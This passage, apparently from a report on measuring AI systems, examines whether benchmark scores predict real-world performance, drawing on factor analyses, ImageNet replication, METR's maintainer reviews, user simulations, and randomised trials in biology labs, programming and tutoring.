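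Kearns's own model makes two changes. It lets size influence the abilities directly, and it replaces the straight line between ability and score with an S-shaped curve, since scores level off near the guessing rate at the bottom and near 100% at the top. Like ordinary factor analysis, but unlike principal component analysis, a common alternative, it also gives each task its own error term. With the two changes, the dominant factor splits into three, which account for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance.

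Most of the change comes from the curve, so it supports the conclusion less strongly than it appears to. Kearns also fitted a version with the curve and without size, and it split the variance almost identically (41%, 37% and 14%). The three new factors still vary with size. Other results in the thesis are better evidence of the effect of size. Allowing for size lowered the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48, so size explains some of the agreement between tasks but leaves much of it unexplained.

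Kearns also tested whether the estimated abilities predict scores on a task left out of the analysis. The average squared error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for a method based on principal components. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and a single task, about the order of events, accounts for roughly 70% of it. The new model may describe these scores better, but the thesis doesn't yet show that it predicts better.

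#### How many factors there are

Other researchers have found a dominant factor in quite different collections of tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor explains 75% of the variance across 156 models and ten benchmarks. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports a factor that explains almost 70%, and up to two more factors that pass a standard check against random data.

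The number of further factors is much less stable. Published counts run from one to eight, depending on the tests and the rule for when to stop adding factors. There is also reason to doubt the factors' names. *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (2026) finds three, which it calls quantitative reasoning, procedural commonsense and misconception resistance. The most prominent questions on these factors come from GSM8K, HellaSwag and TruthfulQA respectively. A factor that lines up with one benchmark could equally be an ability or that benchmark's style of question.

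The dominant factor may also be weakening. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that the factor's share of the variance on four benchmarks fell from 92% to 64% after developers began releasing models trained to reason at length. The 64% comes from only four models, so the weakening is a hypothesis to check on more data.

### Do economic tests measure something separate?

Tests such as GDPval are meant to measure paid work, which matters more to most buyers than academic puzzles do. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) asks whether such tests add anything to a general score. Zhu uses a leaderboard snapshot from July 2026 that covers 421 model configurations (each a model at a particular reasoning setting) and twelve benchmarks. The four economic benchmarks are a test of work at a computer's command line, two tests in which an agent serves customers or handles banking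 requests, and GDPval. Only 96 configurations had scores on all twelve benchmarks, and the main results are based on those.

Zhu fixed the hypotheses and thresholds before the analysis. One factor again accounted for most of the shared variance (74.5%), and a curve based on release date explained about half of the variation in that factor. Removing the straight-line trend over time reduced the factor's share to 59.6%. This drop of 14.9 points fell just short of Zhu's threshold of 15, but its interval runs from −5.3 to 32.7, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

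The economic tests did not form a factor of their own. The rule was to keep a factor only if it was stronger than 95% of those found in random data of the same size. The first factor passed, with a strength of 9.53 against a cutoff of 1.79, but the second did not, with 0.91 against 1.57. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, the economic tests grouped together, though so did two tests from outside the economic group.

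In a second analysis, Zhu left out one economic test at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven, using either their plain average or three factors. The average explained 77.1% of the variance, and the three factors explained 80.8%. The difference in squared error was 0.037, with a 95% interval of 0.019 to 0.055. So several factors predict a little better than a single index, even though the economic tests don't form a distinct group.

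Zhu explains that the two analyses set different bars. With 96 configurations, a factor has to be strong to beat random data, while a small improvement in prediction can still be distinguishable from zero. This is convincing as far as it goes, but the predictive result has some weak points:

- It holds for two linear methods and reverses for two methods based on decision trees, where the three factors did worse by 0.23 and 0.18. The tree methods predicted less well overall, and they may simply need more than 96 cases. Zhu's plan had not said which method would count.
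- The gain was slightly larger for the eight other tests (0.048 on average), so it says nothing special about economic work.
- When Zhu left out one economic test, the other three stayed in. Leaving out all four together would show better whether academic tests alone can predict economic ones.

### Two readings of a strong common factor

Nearly every study finds that models good at one test tend to be good at the others. Some people take this as evidence of a general ability that carries over to new tasks, while others take it as evidence that the tests don't measure the separate abilities they are named after.

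Zhu's predictions support the view that the tests measure a general ability. The average score on eleven tests, most of them academic or technical, explained 77% of the variation in scores on tests where agents carry out work-like tasks. That would be very hard to explain if each test measured only its own narrow skill. Scores on different tests also still agree, though less closely, after Kearns adjusts for model size and Zhu for release date.

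But a strong factor doesn't show that one ability causes the scores. Krakauer points out that psychologists have argued over this for a century, because many small overlapping skills can produce the same pattern as a single cause. AI models also differ from people in ways that raise the correlations between scores. Developers build each model to improve on the last, train on much of the same text and work towards the same published benchmarks. Later models therefore score higher across the tests, whether or not the improvements have a common source.

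Desai and colleagues provide the best evidence for the sceptical reading. If "reasoning" and "knowledge" tests rank models identically, a vendor can't use a high reasoning score as evidence of reasoning in particular. The BBQ result also points to a specific ability that the test may be measuring instead.

Desai and colleagues acknowledge a gap in that evidence, which is that they did not remove the general factor before comparing the labels. Among children aged five to fifteen, shoe size and vocabulary correlate strongly because both increase with age, but shoe size does not measure vocabulary. In the same way, scores on tests of two distinct abilities will correlate across models that range from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters. Splitting the models by date helps a little but leaves large differences in size.

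A small calculation shows how much the choice of models matters. Suppose that scores on two tests each consist of a common part with variance C and a separate part with variance S. Their correlation is

r = C / (C + S)

Suppose the scores on two tests share variance C, and each test also has variance S of its own, so their correlation is C/(C + S). Across several years of models, C might be 9 and S might be 1, for a correlation of 0.9. Among this month's leading models, C might be only 1 because the models are about equally strong. The correlation is then 0.5, although the tests haven't changed. Tests that seem interchangeable on a long leaderboard can therefore give different rankings of the few models a buyer is considering.

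The two readings can both be partly right. A general factor may reflect something real that helps models with many tasks, while individual tests add little evidence about the abilities in their names. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* draws both conclusions from its single factor. A bifactor model, a statistical design that *AI Cartography* (2026) describes, splits each score into a general part and a part specific to the benchmark, so a test maker could show how much the specific part adds. Until test makers do that routinely, a buyer can reasonably use an overall index to draw up a shortlist, but should give little weight to a label such as "legal reasoning" on one of its components.

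### Why a correlation doesn't give an error rate

Even a perfect correlation does not answer the contract firm's main question, because a correlation does not measure how high the scores are. Suppose three products score 80%, 85% and 90% on the vendor's test and find the right notice period in 50%, 55% and 60% of the firm's contracts. The correlation is exactly 1, but even the best product fails to find the right notice period in 40% of the contracts.

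If the firm also knew the typical level, the prediction for one product would still be rough. Say that accuracy on the firm's contracts has a standard deviation of 10 points across products and correlates at 0.9 with the test score. The spread that the test score can't explain is

10 × √(1 − 0.9²) = 4.4 points

A product with a predicted accuracy of 90% could then plausibly have a true accuracy between about 81.5% and 98.5%. To keep wrong calendar entries below 0.5%, the clerk would have to catch 67% of the errors if the true accuracy were 98.5%, and 97% if it were 81.5%.

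Running the product on 200 randomly chosen contracts would be more informative. If it got 180 right, the 95% interval would be about 4 points either way, half as wide. The firm would also not need the 0.9, which nobody could have calculated without first trying many products on similar contracts.

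## Testing whether the score predicts performance in the intended use

Running a product on a sample of the firm's own contracts directly tests how well it does the job. Criterion validity is the degree to which scores on another test, such as the vendor's, predict that performance. To estimate it, a tester needs both the test scores and the outcomes in use for several systems, and so has to decide which outcome to count.

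### Choosing a criterion

The contract firm could count the notice periods that differ from a lawyer's reading, the calendar entries that are still wrong after the clerk's check, or the deadlines that buyers miss over the next year. Missed deadlines are the outcome that costs the firm money, but it would have to wait a year to count them, there might be only three or four, and a buyer can miss a deadline for reasons unrelated to the product. Comparing the notice periods with a lawyer's reading takes a week but leaves out the clerk's check. If the firm is still choosing between products, it can start with that comparison. To decide whether to stop paying the lawyer, it needs to count the calendar entries that are still wrong after the clerk's check, because its 0.5% limit applies to those.

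A noisy criterion makes a good test look bad. If the criterion has a certain reliability (how well it agrees with a repeat of itself), then

observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability

If the criterion has a reliability of 0.5, even a test that tracked the real outcome perfectly would correlate with the criterion at only 0.71. Errors in the test scores lower the correlation further. A tester who finds a weak correlation should therefore check the criterion's reliability before concluding that the test predicts poorly.

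The criterion can also be too similar to the test. If the firm used another set of multiple-choice clause questions as its criterion, the two sets of scores would probably agree well, but the firm would learn little about how well the AI handles its contracts.

### Ranking, level and added information

A test can predict performance in use in one respect and fail in another, so testers need to ask three separate questions:

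- **Does the ranking carry over?** If it does, the systems that score higher on the test also do better in use.
- **Does the level carry over?** If it does, a system that gets 90% on the test gets about 90% in use.
- **Does the test add anything to a general score?** Testers call this incremental validity. If an overall index already explains 70% of the differences between products on the firm's contracts, and adding the clause test raises this to 71%, the firm could have managed without the clause test.

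In the earlier example, the test ranked the three products correctly but overstated each one's score on the firm's contracts by 30 points.

### The ImageNet recreation

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) found something similar with ImageNet in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*. They made a new test set by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. They took photographs from the same website, Flickr, and from a similar period, and paid online workers to check the labels under the original instructions. On 10,000 of the new images, the accuracy of existing models fell by roughly 11 to 14 percentage points, depending on the model, but the order of the models hardly changed.

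| Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet (large) | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet-A (large) | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

Recht and colleagues considered three explanations for the fall. Chance could not account for it, because with 10,000 images the 95% interval is at most about one point either way. Another possibility was that researchers had tuned their models to the old test images over the years. In that case, the later models should have lost the most, since they came after the most tuning. They actually lost slightly less. A straight line fits the results well:

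new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

Each point of accuracy gained on the old images therefore corresponded to a gain of slightly more than a point on the new ones. That left the third explanation, that the new images were slightly harder. When Recht and colleagues built a test set from only the easiest of their candidate images, the models scored almost exactly as well as they had on the old images.

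The best model's error rate rose from 17.1% to 27.8% on the new images, even though they came from the same source and went through the same checks as the originals. A buyer's own cases will usually differ from those in a public test much more than the new images differed from the originals.

The stable ranking is also less useful to buyers choosing between models with similar scores. The models in the study scored from 21% to 83% on the original images, and models with such different scores are likely to stay in the same order. PNASNet and NASNet-A tied on the new images, so the original ranking didn't help in choosing between them.

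### The case for rankings, and what a buyer needs

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt argues in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems) that rankings are the "primary scientific export" of benchmarks and that accuracy figures don't replicate even between similar datasets. Statisticians advised keeping test sets locked away. Researchers instead published theirs and competed on them for years, but the rankings held up. This is why Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning", a phrase that also appears in Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026).

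Salaudeen and Hardt (2024), in *ImageNot*, built a dataset that matched ImageNet's size but was otherwise as different as they could make it. They trained the main model designs of the ImageNet years on the new data, and the designs ranked in exactly the same order as on ImageNet. This is strong evidence that rankings of designs carry over to different data. It is weaker evidence about finished models, which are what most buyers get, because Salaudeen and Hardt retrained every model on the new data before testing it.

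Hardt doesn't think the stability extends to language models. One reason is that developers train them on different and mostly undisclosed data, so a worse model may rank higher because it was trained more on similar tasks. Another is that many leaderboards combine several tasks into one ranking, which can change for irrelevant reasons. Suppose a leaderboard averages each model's rank on three tasks. Model A beats model B on the first two, so A leads with an average rank of 1.33 to B's 1.67. Someone then adds two weak models. Both lose to A and B on the first two tasks but finish between B and A on the third. A drops from second to fourth on that task, its average rank becomes 2.0, and B takes the lead, although neither A nor B has changed.

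Hardt's remedy for unequal practice is to give every model the same training on the task before testing it. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2025) tries this on 61 models and 24 benchmarks. Before this training, rankings on one benchmark poorly predicted rankings on another. Afterward, the rankings largely agreed. The new ranking shows which model has the most potential, which is useful to a company that plans to train a model on its own documents. But the contract firm is buying a finished product, so the one with more practice on notice clauses may be the better choice, even if a rival would overtake it after equal training.

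For agents, the evidence is still limited. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) compares rankings on public and hidden tasks in a contest in which 149 teams built agents for industrial maintenance. In the planning part, the rank correlation was 0.69 across 20 teams, and scores averaged 11.3 points lower on the hidden tasks. In the execution part, the correlation was −0.13, but with 13 teams the interval runs from about −0.64 to 0.45. The paper cites Recht and colleagues as showing that ranks fall when the data change modestly, but in that study accuracy fell and the ranks held.

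One check that Patel and colleagues propose, which would suit a buyer, is to rank agents on some kinds of equipment and see whether the order holds on another kind. The contract firm could do the same with two groups of suppliers.

Even a perfectly stable ranking would not give the firm the error rate it needs. To convert the test score into an accuracy on its own contracts, the firm would need a line like the one for ImageNet. Somebody would first have to measure many products on both the test and the contracts, and the line would be different for each kind of material. Recht and colleagues also recreated CIFAR-10, a test with tiny images, and found a much steeper line. A model with 83% on the original images would get about 72% on the new ones by the ImageNet line and about 68% by the CIFAR-10 line. Hardt's argument is about how benchmarks serve research, and it is compatible with this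 objection, since buyers have to measure error rates themselves if benchmarks can only provide rankings.

### Commonsense tests and eight other tasks

Gevers and Daelemans tested whether repairing a benchmark makes its score a better predictor, and whether the score predicts anything beyond what general ability already does. They ran 23 open models from six families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on four commonsense tests: WinoGrande, HellaSwag (predicting how everyday situations continue), Social IQA and Physical IQA. They also ran the models on a repaired version of each test, such as WinoWhat, a reworded WinoGrande.

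Their criteria were eight other tasks that depend on unstated background knowledge, such as working out what someone falsely believes, what a speaker implies, or whether a sequence of physical events is plausible. To account for general ability, they added three control tests covering grammar, graduate-level science, and mathematics and logic.

Repairing the tests did not improve how well they predicted performance. Most of the repaired tests ranked the models much as the originals had. WinoWhat ranked them differently but predicted no better. Its rank correlation with the false-belief task was 0.35, compared with 0.88 for the original WinoGrande. Repairs can still be useful, because fixing a fault that affects every system equally can make the scores more accurate without changing the ranking.

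The commonsense tests consistently predicted only two of the eight tasks, the one on false beliefs and one on physical events called TRIP. Across all the comparisons, a model's rank on a commonsense test differed from its rank on one of the other tasks by six places on average. Two unrelated rankings of 23 models would differ by an average of 7.7 places, so the typical commonsense ranking predicted the ranking on another task not much better than a random one would. Typically, about one of the top three models on a commonsense test was also in the top three on another task.

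Gevers and Daelemans tested whether the commonsense scores added information by predicting each model family's results from the other five. They measured accuracy with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than guessing the average, and negative for worse ones.

| Task | Size and control tests only | With the best commonsense scores added |
|---|---|---|
| False beliefs | −0.28 | 0.48 |
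| TRIP | 0.04 | 0.45 |

The gains are large, but they are measured against predictions from size and the control tests, which were very poor. Commonsense scores also somewhat improved predictions for a task on what a sentence presupposes. For tasks on emotions and sarcasm, every prediction was worse than simply using the average score. A separate analysis adjusted the correlations for model size, family and the control tests. None remained statistically significant, although with only 23 models the analysis could easily have missed real effects.

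Some of the failures may be due to the criteria. The emotion task has only 31 items, so the standard error of a model's score on it can be as high as 9 points, and no test could predict such scores well. All eight criteria are also tests. Gevers and Daelemans scored them by comparing the probabilities that a model assigned to the possible answers, and nobody would use a model that way at work. Their results are a good reason not to treat a commonsense score as evidence of related abilities in general, but they don't show how well it predicts performance in any particular job.

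### What project maintainers would accept

Programming tests can be checked against a criterion much closer to real work. The developers who maintain an open-source project decide which changes to accept, so a tester can ask them whether they would accept changes that passed a benchmark's automated tests. The research organisation METR did this for SWE-bench Verified in a study published in March 2026. It recruited four maintainers from three of the benchmark's twelve projects and had them review 296 changes written by five AI models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

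The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human changes, all of which the projects had accepted years before. They didn't know which changes came from people. They accepted only about 68% of the human ones, so a rejection doesn't always mean a change is bad. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. For example, a model with an acceptance rate of 34% gets an adjusted rate of 50%.

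After this adjustment, the acceptance rate averaged 24.2 points below the automated test score. Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. METR concluded that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI changes that pass the tests, even after allowing for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions.

The adjustment is uncertain because it depends on only 47 changes. The 95% interval around 68% runs from about 54% to 80%, so an acceptance rate of 34% could mean an adjusted rate anywhere from 43% to 63%. METR's intervals do not include this uncertainty. A team that wants to know how many AI changes its own reviewers will send back needs the raw rate rather than the adjusted one, along with the human rate for comparison.

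The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting changes that had passed the tests:

- The code was poor, for example because it was verbose or ignored the project's conventions.
- The change broke other code.
- The change didn't fix the reported problem.

A company whose developers tidy up every change could accept poor code quality, but it couldn't use a change that leaves the bug in place. The mix of problems differed between models. Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved on Claude 4 Opus mainly in code quality, where GPT-5 was considerably weaker than the Anthropic models.

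The models may also rank somewhat differently by the maintainers' decisions than by the automated tests. METR estimated each model's time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long a person needs) at which the model succeeds half the time. GPT-5 came second of the five by the automated tests, with 39 minutes, but tied for last by the maintainers' decisions, with 2 minutes. METR warns that these estimates are unstable because most of the benchmark's tasks are of similar length, so the change in ranking is only suggestive. The drop in time horizons is clearer, with Claude 4.5 Sonnet's falling from about 50 minutes to 8.

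METR doesn't claim that the models couldn't write acceptable code. Each model had one attempt, while a human developer usually gets comments and revises. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the rejections. The review was somewhat artificial too, because the maintainers couldn't run the projects' usual automatic checks, the problems were old, and some maintainers may have recognised the changes written by humans. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the size of the gap may be quite different for current ones.

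For the main result, METR also assumed that maintainers would reject every change that failed the automated tests. It checked 31 such changes, covering 27 tasks, and found a valid change for only one task. But it did not choose these changes at random, and OpenAI's audit found overly strict tests in many tasks. If the tests reject more valid work than METR's check suggests, the true gap is smaller than 24 points.

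The gap also varied by project, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest, so even a team working on open-source Python code couldn't safely predict its own acceptance rate by subtracting METR's average gap from a benchmark score.

### Predicting success from the demands of a task

The studies so far relate one overall score to another. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, instead try to predict whether a system will get a particular item right. Their method, called ADeLe, describes items and systems on the same scales. (Zhou and colleagues (2026) is the version published in *Nature*.)

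The method starts with 18 scales. Eleven cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover fields of knowledge, and two cover how unusual and long the task is. A language model rates each item's demand on every scale from 0 to 5 or more, following a written guide with examples. For example, a puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble that somebody moved while she was away might get a 4 for understanding other minds and a 0 for quantitative reasoning. A separate rating records how hard it is to guess the answer.

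The researchers then run a system on the rated items. Its ability on a scale is the demand level at which it would succeed half the time, so a system with an ability of 4 is not reliable at level 4. A system with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales will probably fail a new item that demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, because the item demands 4 on the second scale, where the system's ability is only 2.

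To make the predictions, Zhou and colleagues trained a simple statistical model for each system on the ratings and that system's past results. They used 15 language models and 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks. For comparison, they trained a language model to predict success directly from the text of the question.

The table gives each method's AUC and calibration error, both averaged across the 15 models, with more weight given to the stronger ones. AUC measures how well the predictions separate successes from failures (0.5 is no better than chance). Calibration error is the average gap between the predicted and actual success rates.

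| Items to predict | AUC from demand ratings | AUC from question text | Calibration error from demand ratings | Calibration error from question text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New items from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Tasks left out of training | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Benchmarks left out of training | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.04 | 0.12 |

On familiar tasks, the demand ratings predicted success rates more accurately but were no better at separating successes from failures. Their advantage was clearer on new benchmarks, which are the closest of the three settings to a buyer's situation. An overall benchmark score can't separate successes from failures because it gives every item the same chance of success.

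Buyers would most want predictions for the strongest models on new tasks, and those predictions were less accurate. For OpenAI's o1, the most accurate model in the study, AUC fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks, while for GPT-4o it fell only from 0.88 to 0.83. Zhou and colleagues think the collection has too few items hard enough to make the strongest models fail. This shortage may matter more for current models, which are far stronger than o1. The collection also contains only text and has few tasks in which a system must act and adapt. The method was tested only on benchmarks, so the results don't show how well it works on scanned contracts, or on a product that has to search for the clause first.

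A calibration error of 4 points is too large to support a claim about a 0.5% limit. The firm could still use the ratings to decide which contracts need closer attention. If long, amended contracts are rated the most demanding, the firm could include more of them in its own trial or send them straight to the lawyer.

### Running a local validation study

A local validation study tests the system on a sample of cases from the intended use and scores it by the outcome that matters there. It measures the level of performance directly, so it doesn't need a correlation with any public test.

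The firm should list all the contracts the claim covers and draw 200 at random. If it draws extra amended contracts, it will have to weight the results to match the actual mix of contracts. It should leave out any contracts that the vendor or the firm's staff used to set up the product, since the product may have been adjusted to fit them. It should then run the exact version it intends to buy, on the original scans and with no extra help. Before seeing any results, it should write down what counts as a correct answer and what error rate would lead it to reject the product.

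A lawyer should read each contract and record the notice period without seeing the product's answer, because a plausible wrong answer could influence the reading. If some answers need judgement to score, somebody should put the product's answers and a person's answers into the same format and mix them, so that the scorer can't tell which are the product's. A second lawyer should read some of the contracts independently to show how often two experts disagree.

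The clerk's answers also provide a baseline. Without one, METR could have mistaken its maintainers' strictness for a fault in the models. Suppose the product gets 180 of the 200 contracts right and the clerk, working alone, gets 184. Both are right on 170, only the product on 10, only the clerk on 14, and neither on 6. The clerk is ahead by 2 points, but that difference depends entirely on the 24 contracts that only one of them got right. The 95% interval for the product's advantage runs from about −7 to +3 points, so the trial doesn't show which is more accurate.

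For the product's own accuracy, the firm can use the Wilson interval, which works better than the usual formula when a rate is close to 0% or 100%. With a success rate p in n cases, and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 180 successes in 200 cases, this gives about 85% to 93%. To keep wrong calendar entries below 0.5%, the clerk would have to catch about 97% of the product's errors at the lower end of that range and about 93% at the upper end. This trial provides no evidence of whether the clerk can catch that many.

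To test the 0.5% limit itself, the firm has to check finished calendar entries, and many more of them. If none of 600 randomly chosen entries is wrong, the firm can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.5%. If one is wrong, the firm needs a sample of about 950 with no other errors. During the test, the clerk has to work under the same time pressure as in the real job, because two minutes per contract may not be enough to notice a missing amendment.

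## Testing the system together with its users

The firm has to include the clerk in its test because the clerk approves what goes on the calendar. Most AI systems have a similar user, who writes the request, reads the response and decides what to do with it. People leave out information, misread good advice and accept errors, but they also sometimes correct errors, so the outcome can be worse or better than the system's own score suggests.

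Consider a hypothetical medical chatbot that gives the right advice in 95% of cases when it receives a full description. Suppose that 60% of patients mention the decisive symptom, that the chatbot is right for 40% of the others, and that patients act on right advice 80% of the time. The share who receive the right advice and act on it is

(0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 40%) × 80% = 58.4%

If about 60% of similar patients make the right choice without the chatbot, it has hardly helped, even though its score of 95% is correct. That score can't show whether the chatbot helps because it includes no comparison with people working unaided. A trial provides this comparison by randomly assigning people to work with or without the system.

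Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, call the quantity of interest utility, the change in what a person can do because of the system:

utility = capability after using the system − capability before

The "before" can be the person's ability before ever using the system, or their ability to do the same task today without it. The choice matters a great deal for a tutor, because a pupil who solves more problems with the tutor open has gained by the second measure but may have learned nothing. Mondal and Bhardwaj support their argument with 28 cases in which good scores did not lead to useful results. These cases show how things go wrong, but they can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

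### Real patients and simulated users

Studies with real patients don't always have a comparison group. According to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), physicians watched every chat and never had to stop one for the safety reasons set in advance, though they corrected or added to as many as six. Google's parent company funded the study, which took place at one hospital. The study is good evidence that the chatbot can take a history under supervision, but without a comparison group it can't show that patients were better off than with a nurse or a form.

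Cheng (2026), writing for the website 2 Minute Medicine, summarises a study that followed patients from an AI symptom checker to the care they actually sought. The study found less uncertainty and more appropriate use of care. These outcomes are closer to what a health service wants than a score on exam questions, but patients' plans can also change because they have had time to think.

Many developers have a language model play the user to avoid the cost of real users. *SimulatorArena* (2025) argues for this approach because studies with people are expensive, slow and hard to reproduce. It compares simulators with people in 909 conversations about mathematics tutoring and document writing. Simulators given a profile of the user's background and writing style reached a rank correlation of 0.7 with human judgements. This correlation makes them useful for comparing early versions of a product,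 but it doesn't show how often real users would succeed.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) directly measured how often agents succeeded with human and simulated customers. 451 people and 31 language models played the customer in 165 tasks from τ-bench, a test of customer service agents. The simulated customers were too cooperative, wrote in similar styles and showed little realistic frustration or ambiguity. Agents succeeded more often with them than with people.

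Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, compared simulated users with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on the retail tasks from τ-bench. Tests with simulated users overstated agents' performance on moderately difficult tasks and understated it on hard ones. An agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model simulated the user. The simulations were least accurate for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English.

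A developer can't correct a simulated result by subtracting a fixed amount, because the error depends on the tasks, the simulator and the customers. Running even a few dozen of the same tasks with real customers would show whether the simulated customers give misleading results for a particular product.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

By mid-2025, leading language models were outperforming experts on some biology benchmarks. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether such models would help beginners do practical laboratory work. Of 153 people with little laboratory experience, they randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet without AI. Everyone could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, and the staff who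 assessed the results didn't know who had used AI.

The main outcome was completing a core set of three tasks. Four people in the AI group completed the set (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

The 95% interval around 5.2% runs from about 2% to 13%, so most beginners clearly could not complete the work with these models in the time available. The models may still have made a difference, because the interval for the ratio includes a completion rate more than twice as high with AI as without it. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. The actual rates were so low that the study could easily have missed even a substantial benefit.

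Other outcomes suggest a modest benefit. On the cell culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group (P = 0.059). The AI group also had higher completion rates on 21 of the 22 tracked steps. After seeing the data, Hong and colleagues added a combined analysis, which estimated that the success rate with AI on a typical task was 1.4 times the rate without it, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

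Beginners clearly benefited when the work stayed on a screen. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to language models raised novices' accuracy on biology benchmarks from about 5% to over 17%. The study describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, and accuracy itself rose by a factor of about three and a half. So the system's knowledge largely carried over to beginners' answers on screen, whereas Hong and colleagues could not confirm that it carried over to practical work. The two studies used different people and tasks, so the contrast is only suggestive.

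Hong and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that experts write the benchmark questions, while a beginner may not know what to ask and may miss a wrong answer. The second is that the participants may have used the models poorly, although those who used them more were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture. Practical skill also matters. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. A person who scored as well as the models on the benchmarks would probably also be competent in a laboratory, but, as with the bar exam, that inference doesn't hold for a model.

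Newer models have replaced all those in the trial. As Hong and colleagues warn, its result therefore shows what beginners could do with AI in mid-2025, not the most they could do today.

### Experienced programmers

Experts can recognise a wrong answer, but checking for one takes time. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) had 16 developers list real tasks in projects they had worked on for an average of five years. A simulated coin toss determined whether the developer could use AI on each task. The researchers compared how long the 246 tasks took with and without AI allowed, including the time spent on changes a reviewer requested.

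The developers had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI, with an interval from 2% to 39% longer. Afterwards, the developers still believed AI had saved them 20% of their time. Outside experts had also predicted savings, with economists expecting 39% and machine learning researchers 38%. A company that asks its staff whether a tool saves time could therefore get the direction of the effect wrong.

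The system looked more promising when tested alone. Becker and colleagues had preliminary evidence that agents running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the main models in the trial, could often write the core of a fix for several of the same projects, but typically left out documentation or important tests, or broke the projects' style rules. These were among the faults maintainers objected to when METR asked them to review AI changes. Developers in the trial accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output.

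AI could do much of the task, but it didn't follow that it would save an expert time. Becker and colleagues point out that these developers knew their projects unusually well and that the projects were large, with strict standards. AI might have saved time for a newcomer or on a small new project.

METR, which ran the trial, started another in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reports that with AI, tasks took the returning developers 18% less time (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers 4% less time (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero.

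METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. (METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50.) Holding back tasks can lower the measured saving. For example, if AI halves the time for half of a developer's tasks and makes no difference to the others, and all the tasks are equally long, the true saving is 25%. If the developer withholds half of the tasks that AI speeds up, only a third of the tasks left in the trial benefit from AI, and the measured saving is about 17%.

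METR thinks AI was probably helping developers more by early 2026 than a year earlier. The 19% slowdown is not a reliable estimate of the effect of current tools, because both the tools and the way developers use them have changed. Developers' beliefs about how AI affected their speed also differed from the measured effect, which is a more lasting reason to measure it.

### AI tutors in three settings

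A tutor has to solve the problem and also help the student learn to solve it. Three randomised trials reported in 2026 found quite different effects. The effects below are in standard deviations (SD) of the students' results. An effect of 0.26 SD moves a student from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile.

| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee | US university |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 1,763 in 48 school classes | Low-scoring pupils in 18 middle schools | 2,379 undergraduates with 30 instructors |
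| Tutor | Gemini 2.5 Pro, then Gemini 3.0 Pro | Khanmigo | Assistant based on GPT-4o |
| How students used it | In pairs, in lessons that teachers planned and led | By choice, during daily remedial sessions | By choice, through the course website |
| Outcome | Mathematics test | Mathematics test | Final course grade |
| Effect | +0.26 SD after eight weeks | +0.06 to +0.08 SD over a school year | −0.37 SD after one semester |

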